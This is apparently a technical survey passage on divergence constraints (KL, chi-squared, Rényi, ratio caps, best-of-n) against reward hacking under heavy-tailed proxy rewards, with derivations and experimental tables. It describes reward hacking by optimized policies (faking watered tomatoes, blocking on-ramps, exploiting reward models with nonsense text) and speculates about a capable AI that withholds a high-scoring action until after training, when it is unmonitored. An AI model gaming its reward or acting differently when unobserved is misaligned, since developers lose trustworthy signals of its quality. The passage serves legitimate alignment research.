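D_α(P‖Q) = log E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. It never decreases as α rises, so a budget of a given size is stricter at a higher order. A quantilizer without ties has the same divergence, log(1/q), at every order, because all the outputs it can produce have the same density ratio, 1/q.

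Hölder's inequality generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz to other powers. For any non-negative f, with k = α/(α − 1),

E_P[f] ≤ exp(D_α/k) × (E_Q[f^k])^(1/k)

A Rényi budget of order α therefore limits the average of f whenever f has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), that is, whenever f raised to this power has a finite average. The Pareto construction shows that a finite moment of lower order is not enough. Giving scores above t a probability of c/t adds about c^α × t^(a(α−1)−α) to the average inside the logarithm, and this term goes to zero as t grows if a is below α/(α − 1).

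| Constraint | What the cost must have under the base policy | Pareto tails t^(−a) covered |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | an upper limit | none |
| KL | a light upper tail | none |
| Rényi, order 1.1 | a finite 11th moment | a > 11 |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | a finite third moment | a > 3 |
| Chi-squared (order 2) | a finite variance | a > 2 |
| Rényi, order 4 | a finite moment of order 4/3 | a > 1.33 |
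| Cap on the density ratio | a finite mean | a > 1 |

Stretched exponential tails have finite moments of every order, so any Rényi order above 1 covers them.

Only a cap on the density ratio keeps the optimized policy's average cost finite for every cost with a finite average under the base policy. If the ratio has no upper limit, we can pick infinitely many separate groups of outputs, with ratios above 2 in the first, above 4 in the second, above 8 in the third, and so on. We can then choose a cost that is zero outside these groups and for which they contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the base policy's average, for a total of 1. The optimized policy multiplies each contribution by at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, so every group adds at least 1 to its average, which is therefore infinite.

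Total variation distance, at the other end of the table, measures how much probability moves, however rare the output that receives it. The optimal policy under a total-variation budget therefore moves probability from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest-scoring one. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely, even if the base policy imitates trusted people perfectly.

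A total-variation limit of 1% lets the probability of a crash plan rise from one in a million to 1% if it is the most profitable plan. A KL budget of 0.0002 nats also keeps every event within one percentage point of its base rate, by Pinsker's inequality, but it limits the crash plan's probability to 63 in a million. A total-variation limit does not bound the average score even when scores are Gaussian, because moving a small fixed amount of probability to ever higher scores raises the average without limit.

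### From proxy reward to true reward

The bounds so far limit how far an average can move, but developers also want to know whether true utility improves. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) address this by defining reward hacking in terms of correlation. A reward function is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

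In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate highway traffic. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes, and the two are correlated when people drive normally. The optimized cars block an on-ramp, so the highway flows freely while drivers on the ramp wait indefinitely.

Write σ_U and σ_V for the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Their theorem states that

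(E_P[V] − E_Q[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ (E_P[U] − E_Q[U])/σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The result follows from the chi-squared bound. After both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals their correlation r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. The remainder also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Optimization can raise its average by at most √χ², so any gain in the average proxy reward beyond √(1 − r²) · √χ² must come from true reward.

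In the previous section's example of Gaussian utility and independent Pareto error with tail t⁻³, the proxy and utility have a correlation of 0.76. With a chi-squared budget of 0.1, the best policy for the proxy raises it by 0.42. The theorem guarantees that utility rises by at least 0.14. It actually rises by about 0.24, because the policy's density ratio is nearly a linear function of the proxy, so utility rises in proportion to its covariance with the proxy. A KL budget allows the whole proxy gain to come from error. A much larger chi-squared budget also loses the benefit, because the best policy then keeps only the highest proxy scores, which come almost entirely from error.

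The right-hand side of the theorem can be negative, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that no general guarantee of improvement is possible. Developers can still check a particular policy if they know r, since the other terms involve only the proxy and the two policies. Estimating r requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behavior.

### Occupancy measures

For an agent that acts over many steps, the theorem compares the two policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure gives the share of time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting less:

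μ_P(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E_P[ Σ γ^t × 1{situation s and action a at step t} ]

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A policy's discounted average reward is the average reward over its occupancy measure, so the chi-squared bound applies to it directly.

RLHF instead compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. The two comparisons coincide for a chatbot that writes one response, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the base policy's, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, limiting the divergence between action probabilities, by almost any measure, gives no lower bound on true reward.

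They tested the constraints in five settings, including traffic and insulin. The third was a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignored the political damage from lockdowns. The fourth was a language model trained on a small reward model and scored by a larger one. The fifth was a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can make them all appear watered by standing in a sprinkler. Since the occupancy ratio has no simple formula, the researchers estimated it by training a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

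| Setting | Base policy | No constraint | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
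| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Optimizing without a constraint did worse than the base policy in every setting. Constraining occupancy instead of actions made the larger difference in the insulin and pandemic settings, where action constraints barely improved on the base policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared mattered much less, except in the grid world. For the language model, the KL and chi-squared results differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which a developer without access to the true reward could not have identified.

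### The best policy under a Rényi budget

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy that gets the most proxy reward from a Rényi budget. If the budget is too small to put all the probability on the top-scoring outputs, the density ratio is proportional to

(U − t)^(1/(α−1)) for scores above a threshold t, and 0 below it

Above the threshold, the ratio grows as a power of the score. At α = 2, this growth is linear. As α increases, the exponent approaches zero and the ratio becomes a step, which gives the quantilizer. As α falls to 1, the exponent grows without limit and the policy approaches exponential tilting. The protection against extreme scores comes from the ratio growing as a power of the score instead of exponentially. The paper attributes this protection to the threshold, but the threshold removes only low scores.

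Their main theorem on rewards covers tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), which includes stretched exponentials when θ is below 1. The average proxy reward rises by at most

C × ( 2^(1/θ) × [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2 )

C measures the spread of the reward under the base policy, and c depends only on α and θ. The possible gain therefore grows at most with the square root of the budget for Gaussian-like tails (θ = 2), linearly for exponential tails (θ = 1), and quadratically for θ = 1/2.

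At small budgets the formula is very loose. With α = 2 and θ = 1/2, its upper bound on the gain is at least 8.9C even when the two policies are identical and the actual gain is zero. The formula also doesn't apply to power-law tails, though Hölder's inequality covers them if the order is high enough. More importantly, the theorem bounds only proxy reward. It rules out infinite proxy reward on a fixed budget, but a policy can satisfy it without gaining any true utility.

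### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, connect the chi-squared divergence to something developers can measure: the reward model's error on the base policy's own outputs. If X is that error, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

E_P[|X|] ≤ √((1 + χ²) × E_Q[X²])

For example, if the root-mean-square error under the base policy is 0.1, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 from the base policy has an average error of at most 1.

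Chi-squared preference optimization is a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the tilting formula, which makes the difference in reward between two responses equal to β times the difference in their log density ratios, log(P/Q). The new method replaces log(P/Q) with P/Q + log(P/Q). The first term comes from a chi-squared penalty and the second from a KL penalty. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, so each ratio still determines a reward.

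If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this combined penalty has a density ratio of at most 1 + R/β, while the KL penalty alone allows up to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and 22,026.

In one of the paper's examples, the base policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two risky responses with probability 1 in 2,000. One risky response is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all remaining responses. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither risky response, so a reward model trained on it may assign a value of 1 to the risky response that is worth 0.

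If it does, exponential tilting with β = 0.05 produces the worthless risky response 96% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The combined penalty with the same β produces that response 0.5% of the time and raises the average to 0.497. A better β for the KL penalty narrows the gap, but the highest average the KL penalty can reach is 0.47.

The paper's general guarantee is that, with n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of any other policy P* by at most a constant times √((1 + χ²(P*‖Q))/n). The shortfall is therefore small relative to every P* that stays near the base policy. The proof assumes that labelers' choices follow the log-odds model of preferences and that the policies under consideration include the ideal one. The constant grows like exp(2R), which is 22,026 at R = 5.

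### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has a ratio cap without any penalty. It can return an output y only if at least one of its n draws is y, which happens with probability at most n × Q(y). Its density ratio is therefore at most n, and for any non-negative cost

E_P[c] ≤ n × E_Q[c]

This is the quantilizer's bound with q = 1/n. With n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, best-of-n chooses a one-in-a-million crash plan at most 5.8% of the time, while a general policy with the same 10 nats of KL could choose it 76% of the time.

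Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. If the base policy has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and grows without limit. The formula is accurate when drawing the same output twice is very unlikely, as with long responses.

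The average score of best-of-n stays finite with heavy-tailed proxies. Zhang and colleagues show that for stretched exponential tails, the average grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). For the Pareto tail t⁻³, the average grows as the cube root of n and reaches about 6.3 at n = 100.

The cap does not stop true reward from falling as n grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that a reward model has root-mean-square error ε under the base policy. Because the ratio is at most n, the average error of the chosen output is at most √n × ε. They construct cases where the loss of true reward grows at about this rate. A small n avoids such errors but may miss the best outputs. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method.

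Inference-time pessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. It draws a set of outputs and uses their scores to find a threshold. It then draws again, accepts each output with a probability that rises linearly with its score above the threshold, and returns the first one accepted. About R/β draws are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and more draws never weaken the guarantee. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of inference-time pessimism did not fall.

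### Bounded and clipped rewards

Developers can instead bound the proxy reward. If the proxy U lies between 0 and R, the weight exp(U/β) is at most exp(R/β) and the normalizing constant Z is at least 1. The tilted policy's density ratio to the base policy is therefore at most exp(R/β), so its expected loss is at most exp(R/β) times the base policy's.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But the cost bound is useful only if β is not much smaller than the proxy's range, R. With R = 4 and β = 0.1, the cap is e^(R/β) = e^40, about 2 × 10¹⁷. For the same range, a cap of 100 requires a β of at least 0.87.

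A more basic objection is that clipping misrepresents goals whose real value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider very large gains or losses if its rewards were clipped to a fixed range. Suppose one plan earns $10,000 for certain. Another earns $20,000 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $1 billion in the remaining case, for an average loss of about $980,000. If the reward clips gains and losses at $1 million, the second plan's average becomes a gain of $18,980, so the agent prefers it.

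Clipping only the gains fixes this example and still limits the density ratio, but it makes the agent undervalue rare successes. If gains are capped at $1 million, a one-in-1,000 chance of earning $1 billion counts as only $1,000, though it is worth $1 million on average. Clipping does less harm when the score isn't the real goal. For instance, researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1.

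Another change is to lower the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace a single score with a distribution of possible scores r and optimize

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The adjusted reward approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest possible score as β goes to zero. If eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1, the mean is 0.6, but with β = 0.5 the adjusted reward is −0.23. When the distribution of possible scores has a heavy lower tail, the average in this formula can be infinite, so the paper suggests using low quantiles instead. None of these adjustments helps if all the reward models overrate the same output.

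### The cost in useful optimization

Every policy with a density ratio of at most 100 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99, and every policy within that chi-squared limit has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats. Each stronger constraint removes some policies that the weaker one allows. For each constraint, the next table gives the largest possible gain in a utility with standard deviation 1 if developers could optimize it directly. It also gives the highest probability that each of two rare events can reach.

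| Constraint | Gain, Gaussian utility | Gain, exponential utility | One-in-1,000 success | One-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 4.6 nats | 3.03 | 6.64 | 75% | 38% |
| Chi-squared at most 99 | 2.75 | 4.91 | 32% | 1% |
| Density ratio at most 100 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 9.5% | 0.01% |

The ratio cap gives up only 12% of the gain available under KL when utility is Gaussian, and 31% when it is exponential. The loss is greatest when success depends on outputs that the base policy rarely produces, because the cap limits good and bad outputs alike.

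Developers could loosen the density ratio cap until it allows the improvement they need, and it would still limit rare disasters far more tightly than a KL or chi-squared budget that allows the same improvement. For the math problem that the base policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, the KL budget that allowed a success rate of one half also let the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster rise to 24%. Allowing the same success rate takes a chi-squared budget of 249, which limits that probability to 1.6%, or a density ratio cap of 500, which limits it to 0.05%.

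The stronger constraints are also harder to verify from samples. At a threshold of one million, nearly all of the Pareto construction's chi-squared divergence comes from outputs so rare that a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The estimated divergence would then be close to zero. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its cap is known from the number of draws.

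## Whether reward models have heavy tails and whether training exploits them

The failure of KL budgets under heavy-tailed error matters in practice only if real proxy rewards have heavy tails and training produces policies that exploit them. Measurements so far mostly suggest that learned reward models have light tails. Only a few experiments have trained policies on heavy-tailed rewards, and their results have more than one explanation.

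### Tails over a finite range

A language model can write only finitely many responses, so their scores have a maximum. That maximum must be low to protect a developer from the failure that the theorems about heavy tails describe.

The shape of the tail matters only over the scores that an optimizer can reach. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that raising the average reward with outputs that score above t takes at most log(1/Q(U > t))/t nats of KL divergence per unit of reward. For the Pareto tail t⁻³, this bound falls from 0.69 at a score of 10 to 0.14 at 100 and 0.02 at 1,000. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it rises from 2.2 at a score of 3 to 5.3 at 10. If the bound keeps falling up to the highest reachable score, the reward is heavy-tailed for practical purposes.

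A tail can also be heavy but too far out to matter. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated best-of-n sampling with bounded true utility and independent errors whose tails fall as a power of their size. With a power of −2.5, average utility rose and then fell as n increased to 512. With a power of −30, it was still rising at 512, although it must eventually return to the base policy's average. The top fraction δ of the base policy's outputs has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ, so a defect confined to the top millionth barely affects the result at n = 512.

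### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that had done reasonably well on a public benchmark: an OpenAssistant model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

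They judged the tails with quantile plots and the Hill estimator. A quantile plot sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at the same rank in a sample from a reference distribution. If the points form a straight line, the two distributions have the same shape. With an exponential reference, the plot ends in a straight line or flattens if the tail is light, and keeps getting steeper if the tail is heavy.

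The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th highest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power-law tail t^(−a), the result is about 1/a for any k. The table gives the estimator's large-sample value for four distributions, using different fractions of the highest scores.

| Distribution | Top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
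| Exponential | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Stretched exponential, exp(−√(2x)) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Pareto, t⁻³ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The estimate stabilizes only for power laws, not for all heavy tails as Kwa and colleagues expected. A stretched exponential tail is heavy enough to defeat a KL budget, but its estimate drifts toward zero, as estimates for light tails do. The exponential quantile plot is the more relevant test because the exponential distribution is the border between light and heavy tails.

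Starling's scores for Llama's text looked approximately Gaussian. The exponential plot bent downward, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens also looked Gaussian. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a Gaussian's, but the exponential plot had one outlier and was compatible with either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range. A true value of 0.20 would mean a heavy tail with a power of −5, but the table shows that light tails can produce similar estimates. The Llama result matters more because Llama is a much more realistic base policy than random tokens.

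A light-tailed proxy usually has light-tailed error, unless utility and error are both heavy-tailed and cancel each other. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual, but clipping a trading agent's reward would produce it, because the proxy would be bounded while true profits, and therefore the error, could still be heavy-tailed.

A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about responses much rarer than one in 16,000. Suppose one response in a million scored 1,000 points above the average. The sample would have a 98% chance of containing none of them, but a policy that produced them 1% of the time would raise the average score by 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats.

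### Searching for high scores

To look beyond the sample, Kwa and colleagues used an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2377, and the natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was −1339.70. If a policy writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise follows Llama, its divergence is about

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats

The paper prints a minus sign before 1339.70, which would make the divergence negative, but its result of 13.35 is correct. It gives the gain in average reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0257. The printed terms actually give 0.0190. The stated gain is right only if Llama's average reward is −0.3329, in which case the sum should read

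0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257

Both figures are tiny for a divergence of 13.35 nats. If rewards are Gaussian, keeping only the highest-scoring responses at that divergence would raise the average reward by 4.9 standard deviations. Using the sequence 1% of the time would match that gain only if the sequence scored about 485 standard deviations above the average.

This result shows that one particular sequence is a poor way to gain reward, but not that high rewards always require this much KL divergence. Producing that exact string takes 1,340 nats, and many responses that are more likely may score just as well. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the possible sequences, so they can't rule out a heavier tail elsewhere.

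### Newer reward models

More recent measurements also suggest light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) reports scores for two partial solutions to a competition math problem. A small Llama model completed each one 5,000 times, and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the results. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian. These are only two examples, and 5,000 samples cover even less of the tail than Kwa and colleagues' 16,000.

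Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models. This index equals 1/a for a power law and zero for an exponential. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.91 and 0.92. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is set to keep the top 5% of scores.

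The scale of the scores mattered even more. When Zhou expressed toxicity as a probability, the four indices were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. Converting the same scores to log-odds, which preserves their order, brought the indices to between −0.18 and 0. The conversion doesn't affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. But KL-penalized training uses the scores' values, so a developer has to measure the tail on the scale that training uses. Even then, an index of zero doesn't guarantee a light tail, because heavy-tailed stretched exponentials also have an index of zero.

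Some papers use "heavy tail" in a different sense. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Its estimates varied widely across 500 prompts. They don't show the kind of tail that defeats a KL budget, but they suggest that the shape can differ from prompt to prompt, so a sample pooled over many prompts could hide a few with much heavier tails.

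### High scores and correct answers

Light tails do not ensure that a high score means a good answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses per problem with six recent reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger spread. As n grows, best-of-n depends more on the spread than on the average, so its accuracy can rise at first and then fall, even if both sets of scores are Gaussian.

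If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²) )

For example, if correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this happens at about n = 260, a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

Gui and colleagues checked how often this kind of failure occurs, using public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of the responses was less accurate than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. One of the six used a Starling 7B reward model. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random,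 although Kwa and colleagues had found no clear sign of heavy tails in the Starling model they measured.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the highest scores predicts where a limit on n would help, and found that it did worse than guessing. A measure of the accuracy of the highest-scoring responses, computed on separate data, ranked a case that needed a limit above one that didn't 98% of the time. A developer who can check answers therefore learns more from the accuracy of high-scoring responses than from the shape of the reward's tail. With 32 responses per prompt, a developer can't use either measure to establish what happens at larger n.

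### Training with heavy-tailed rewards

Since open reward models appear light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails to compare KL penalties with Rényi penalties. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on dialogues to make the base policy and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B as the proxy reward model. They used a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, only to score the results, and they call its score the gold reward.

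They first rescaled the proxy reward using its average and spread under the base policy. They then raised its absolute value to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its original sign. Power 1 leaves the rescaled reward unchanged. The higher powers keep the responses in the same order but make the largest scores much larger. At power 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. The researchers trained for up to 1,500 steps with penalties of order 1 (KL) to 10, all with β = 1, and evaluated each policy on 128 held-out prompts.

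With a KL penalty and powers above 1, the proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 or more, the evaluator's score rose and then leveled off.

This pattern does not match catastrophic Goodhart very closely, because the evaluator's score collapsed as the divergence grew, not as it went to zero. A collapse as divergence grows is the ordinary overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured with unmodified rewards.

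Raising the rewards to a power lengthens the tail, but it also changes how strongly training favors one response over another. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its standard form, it scores several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Their normalized rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training encourages the two better ones. At power 8 they become −0.66, −0.65, −0.42 and 1.72, and training discourages all but the best. If one response in the group is very bad, the other three instead get almost equal normalized rewards. Either change could degrade a policy even without the mechanism in the theorem.

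The evaluator is another reward model. When its score falls while the proxy's rises, at least one must be wrong, and the stronger model is more likely to be right. When both scores rise, the two models may share an error. Human ratings or tasks with checkable answers would be better evidence of true utility.

The largest problem is the choice of β, because at equal β a Rényi penalty of order above 1 is at least as strong as a KL penalty. This follows because Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, and KL divergence is the order-1 case. For example, shifting a Gaussian by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2 and an order-α Rényi divergence of αm²/2. An order-10 penalty with β = 1 therefore restrains such a shift as much as a KL penalty with β = 10. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, so the Rényi runs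 may have plateaued only because the stronger penalty stopped them before the decline.

To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues would have to run KL penalties with several values of β and compare the evaluator's score at equal KL divergence. They report no such comparison. They do plot the evaluator's score against the proxy reward, and the Rényi curves rise over their whole range. But the plot would look the same if the Rényi runs never reached the proxy scores at which the KL runs declined.

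A second experiment added random noise from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution to the reward. The evaluator's score again leveled off, but Zhang and colleagues list only orders 2 to 10 for this test, so it has no KL run for comparison. The noise also averaged zero for every response, so a policy could not raise its expected reward by exploiting it.

### Rewards for nonsensical text

In another test by Zhang and colleagues, the extreme rewards came from weaknesses in the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model can give very high scores to nonsensical text, and the researchers trained a policy in a setting that exposed this weakness. With a KL penalty, the Skywork reward kept rising, while the score from a separate OpenAssistant reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and then leveled off. The rewards also had a heavier upper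 tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties.

This is better evidence that heavy tails can matter, because nobody reshaped the reward by hand. It also shows a limit of the earlier measurements, because a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to text that the base policy almost never produces. But β was again 1 for every penalty. The heavier tail was also measured on rewards collected during these runs, while the theorem concerns the tail under the base policy. A policy that has moved further toward nonsense will receive more extreme scores, whatever the tail was at the start. A separate reward model may itself be unreliable on nonsensical text.

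### Whether training would find the bad policies

Many policies can score highly, and the dynamics of training determine which one it reaches, so Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must end in catastrophic Goodhart. For a fixed budget, though, their toy model predicts that an AI would give up quality to make its errors larger.

The toy model assumes that the AI can make its errors larger at will, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy has sampled. In the Pareto example, the base policy's outputs score above 1,000 one time in a billion. If a run samples two million responses from the base policy, there is only a 0.2% chance that any of them will score that high, and the highest score will typically be somewhat above 100.

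Scores in that range can already have a large effect. Outputs that score above 126 have a base rate of one in two million. If training makes them occur 1% of the time, the average reward rises by 1.9, or 2.2 standard deviations, at a divergence of 0.09 nats. With Gaussian scores, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.42 standard deviations. As training makes the policy write moderately strange text more often, the policy also becomes more likely to sample stranger text that scores even higher, so estimates based on the base policy's probabilities understate how high scores can go in a long run.

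Reward normalization weakens the incentive for extreme scores. In a group of n responses, no normalized reward can exceed √(n − 1), and a response reaches this limit only when all the others tie. The limit is 1.73 for the groups of four in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment and 2.65 for the groups of eight in the nonsense test. The policies in the theorem work because an output with twice the score adds as much to the average reward when produced half as often. With normalization, a response that already far exceeds the rest of its group gains almost nothing from a higher score, so training does little to favor rare, enormous errors over common, moderate ones.

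Normalization can still reinforce errors. A response that scores well above its group receives nearly the maximum normalized reward of 1.73, whether its high score reflects quality or proxy error. Normalization makes it less likely that a policy earns a huge reward at almost no KL divergence, but the policy can still exploit the proxy often and at a larger divergence.

Extreme rewards should also be easy to notice in a log of proxy scores. Outputs that occur with frequency p can raise the average score by c only if they score at least c/p above the original average. For one output in 100,000 to raise the average by 10 standard deviations, it must score a million standard deviations above the original average, and a simple alarm would catch the first such score.

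An alarm can fail if true utility is heavy-tailed too, as trading profits are, because someone then has to decide whether a record score is a success or an error. It might also fail if a capable AI that pursued reward for its own sake worked out a high-scoring action without trying it, then first took it after training, when nobody is computing scores. This second failure is speculative, and none of these experiments tests it.

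An alarm on the proxy reward also misses harm that the proxy ignores. A trading plan that loses $1 billion but earns only one extra point of proxy reward would look ordinary in the log. Developers would need a separate measure of losses to guard against it, or a base policy that almost never chooses such plans.

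## How the guarantee depends on the base policy and on how KL is counted

Every bound so far depends on the base policy's rate of bad outcomes. Developers usually train the base policy to imitate people, but its rate of bad outcomes can be higher than theirs.

### Closeness to an imitator

The trusted policy, T, is the people's own behavior. Training a model Q to predict what people do makes KL(T‖Q) small, and a KL budget keeps KL(P‖Q) small for the optimized policy P. Cohen and colleagues point out that these two facts set no limit on KL(P‖T). This is because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third.

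The paper's example has two outcomes. The trusted policy T never takes a certain action, while the imitator Q and the optimized policy P both take it with probability ε/2. For ε = 0.02, KL(P‖Q) is zero and KL(T‖Q) is 0.01 nats, but KL(P‖T) is infinite because P sometimes takes the action and T never does.

Suppose human traders would never choose a crash plan, and a model imitating them gives such plans a total probability of one in a million. If the model is otherwise perfect, KL(T‖Q) is a millionth of a nat, far too little to notice in its prediction error. Yet a budget of 1 nat lets the optimized policy choose a crash plan up to 9.5% of the time, by the event bound.

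### Simple behavior in new situations

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues suggests that better imitation would not solve this problem. It concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every predictor that a computer program can express. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts people's actions.

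The argument has three steps.

1. Take any program that predicts people well and add an instruction: once event E happens, stop imitating people and choose actions that bring the proxy reward U close to its maximum. If E has never happened, the modified program has made exactly the same predictions as the original, so no amount of past data can separate them.
2. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. This holds for every program, so at least that fraction of the imitator's total weight belongs to programs that will pursue U after E.
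3. When E happens, a policy that pursues U therefore has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ relative to the imitator, whatever sequence of actions follows. Its KL divergence is at most Δ × ln 2 nats for the rest of the agent's life.

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which in nats gives a valid bound about twice as large.)

If the instruction were 20 bits long, the behavior would have a base probability of about one in a million, so adopting it permanently would take at most 13.9 nats. A 1-nat budget guarantees that a behavior stays below 1% only if its base rate is below about 10⁻⁴⁶, which corresponds to a 153-bit instruction.

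The theorem holds without heavy tails, since U lies between 0 and 1. More training data helps very little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound. The simplest events that have never happened do become more complex as experience accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

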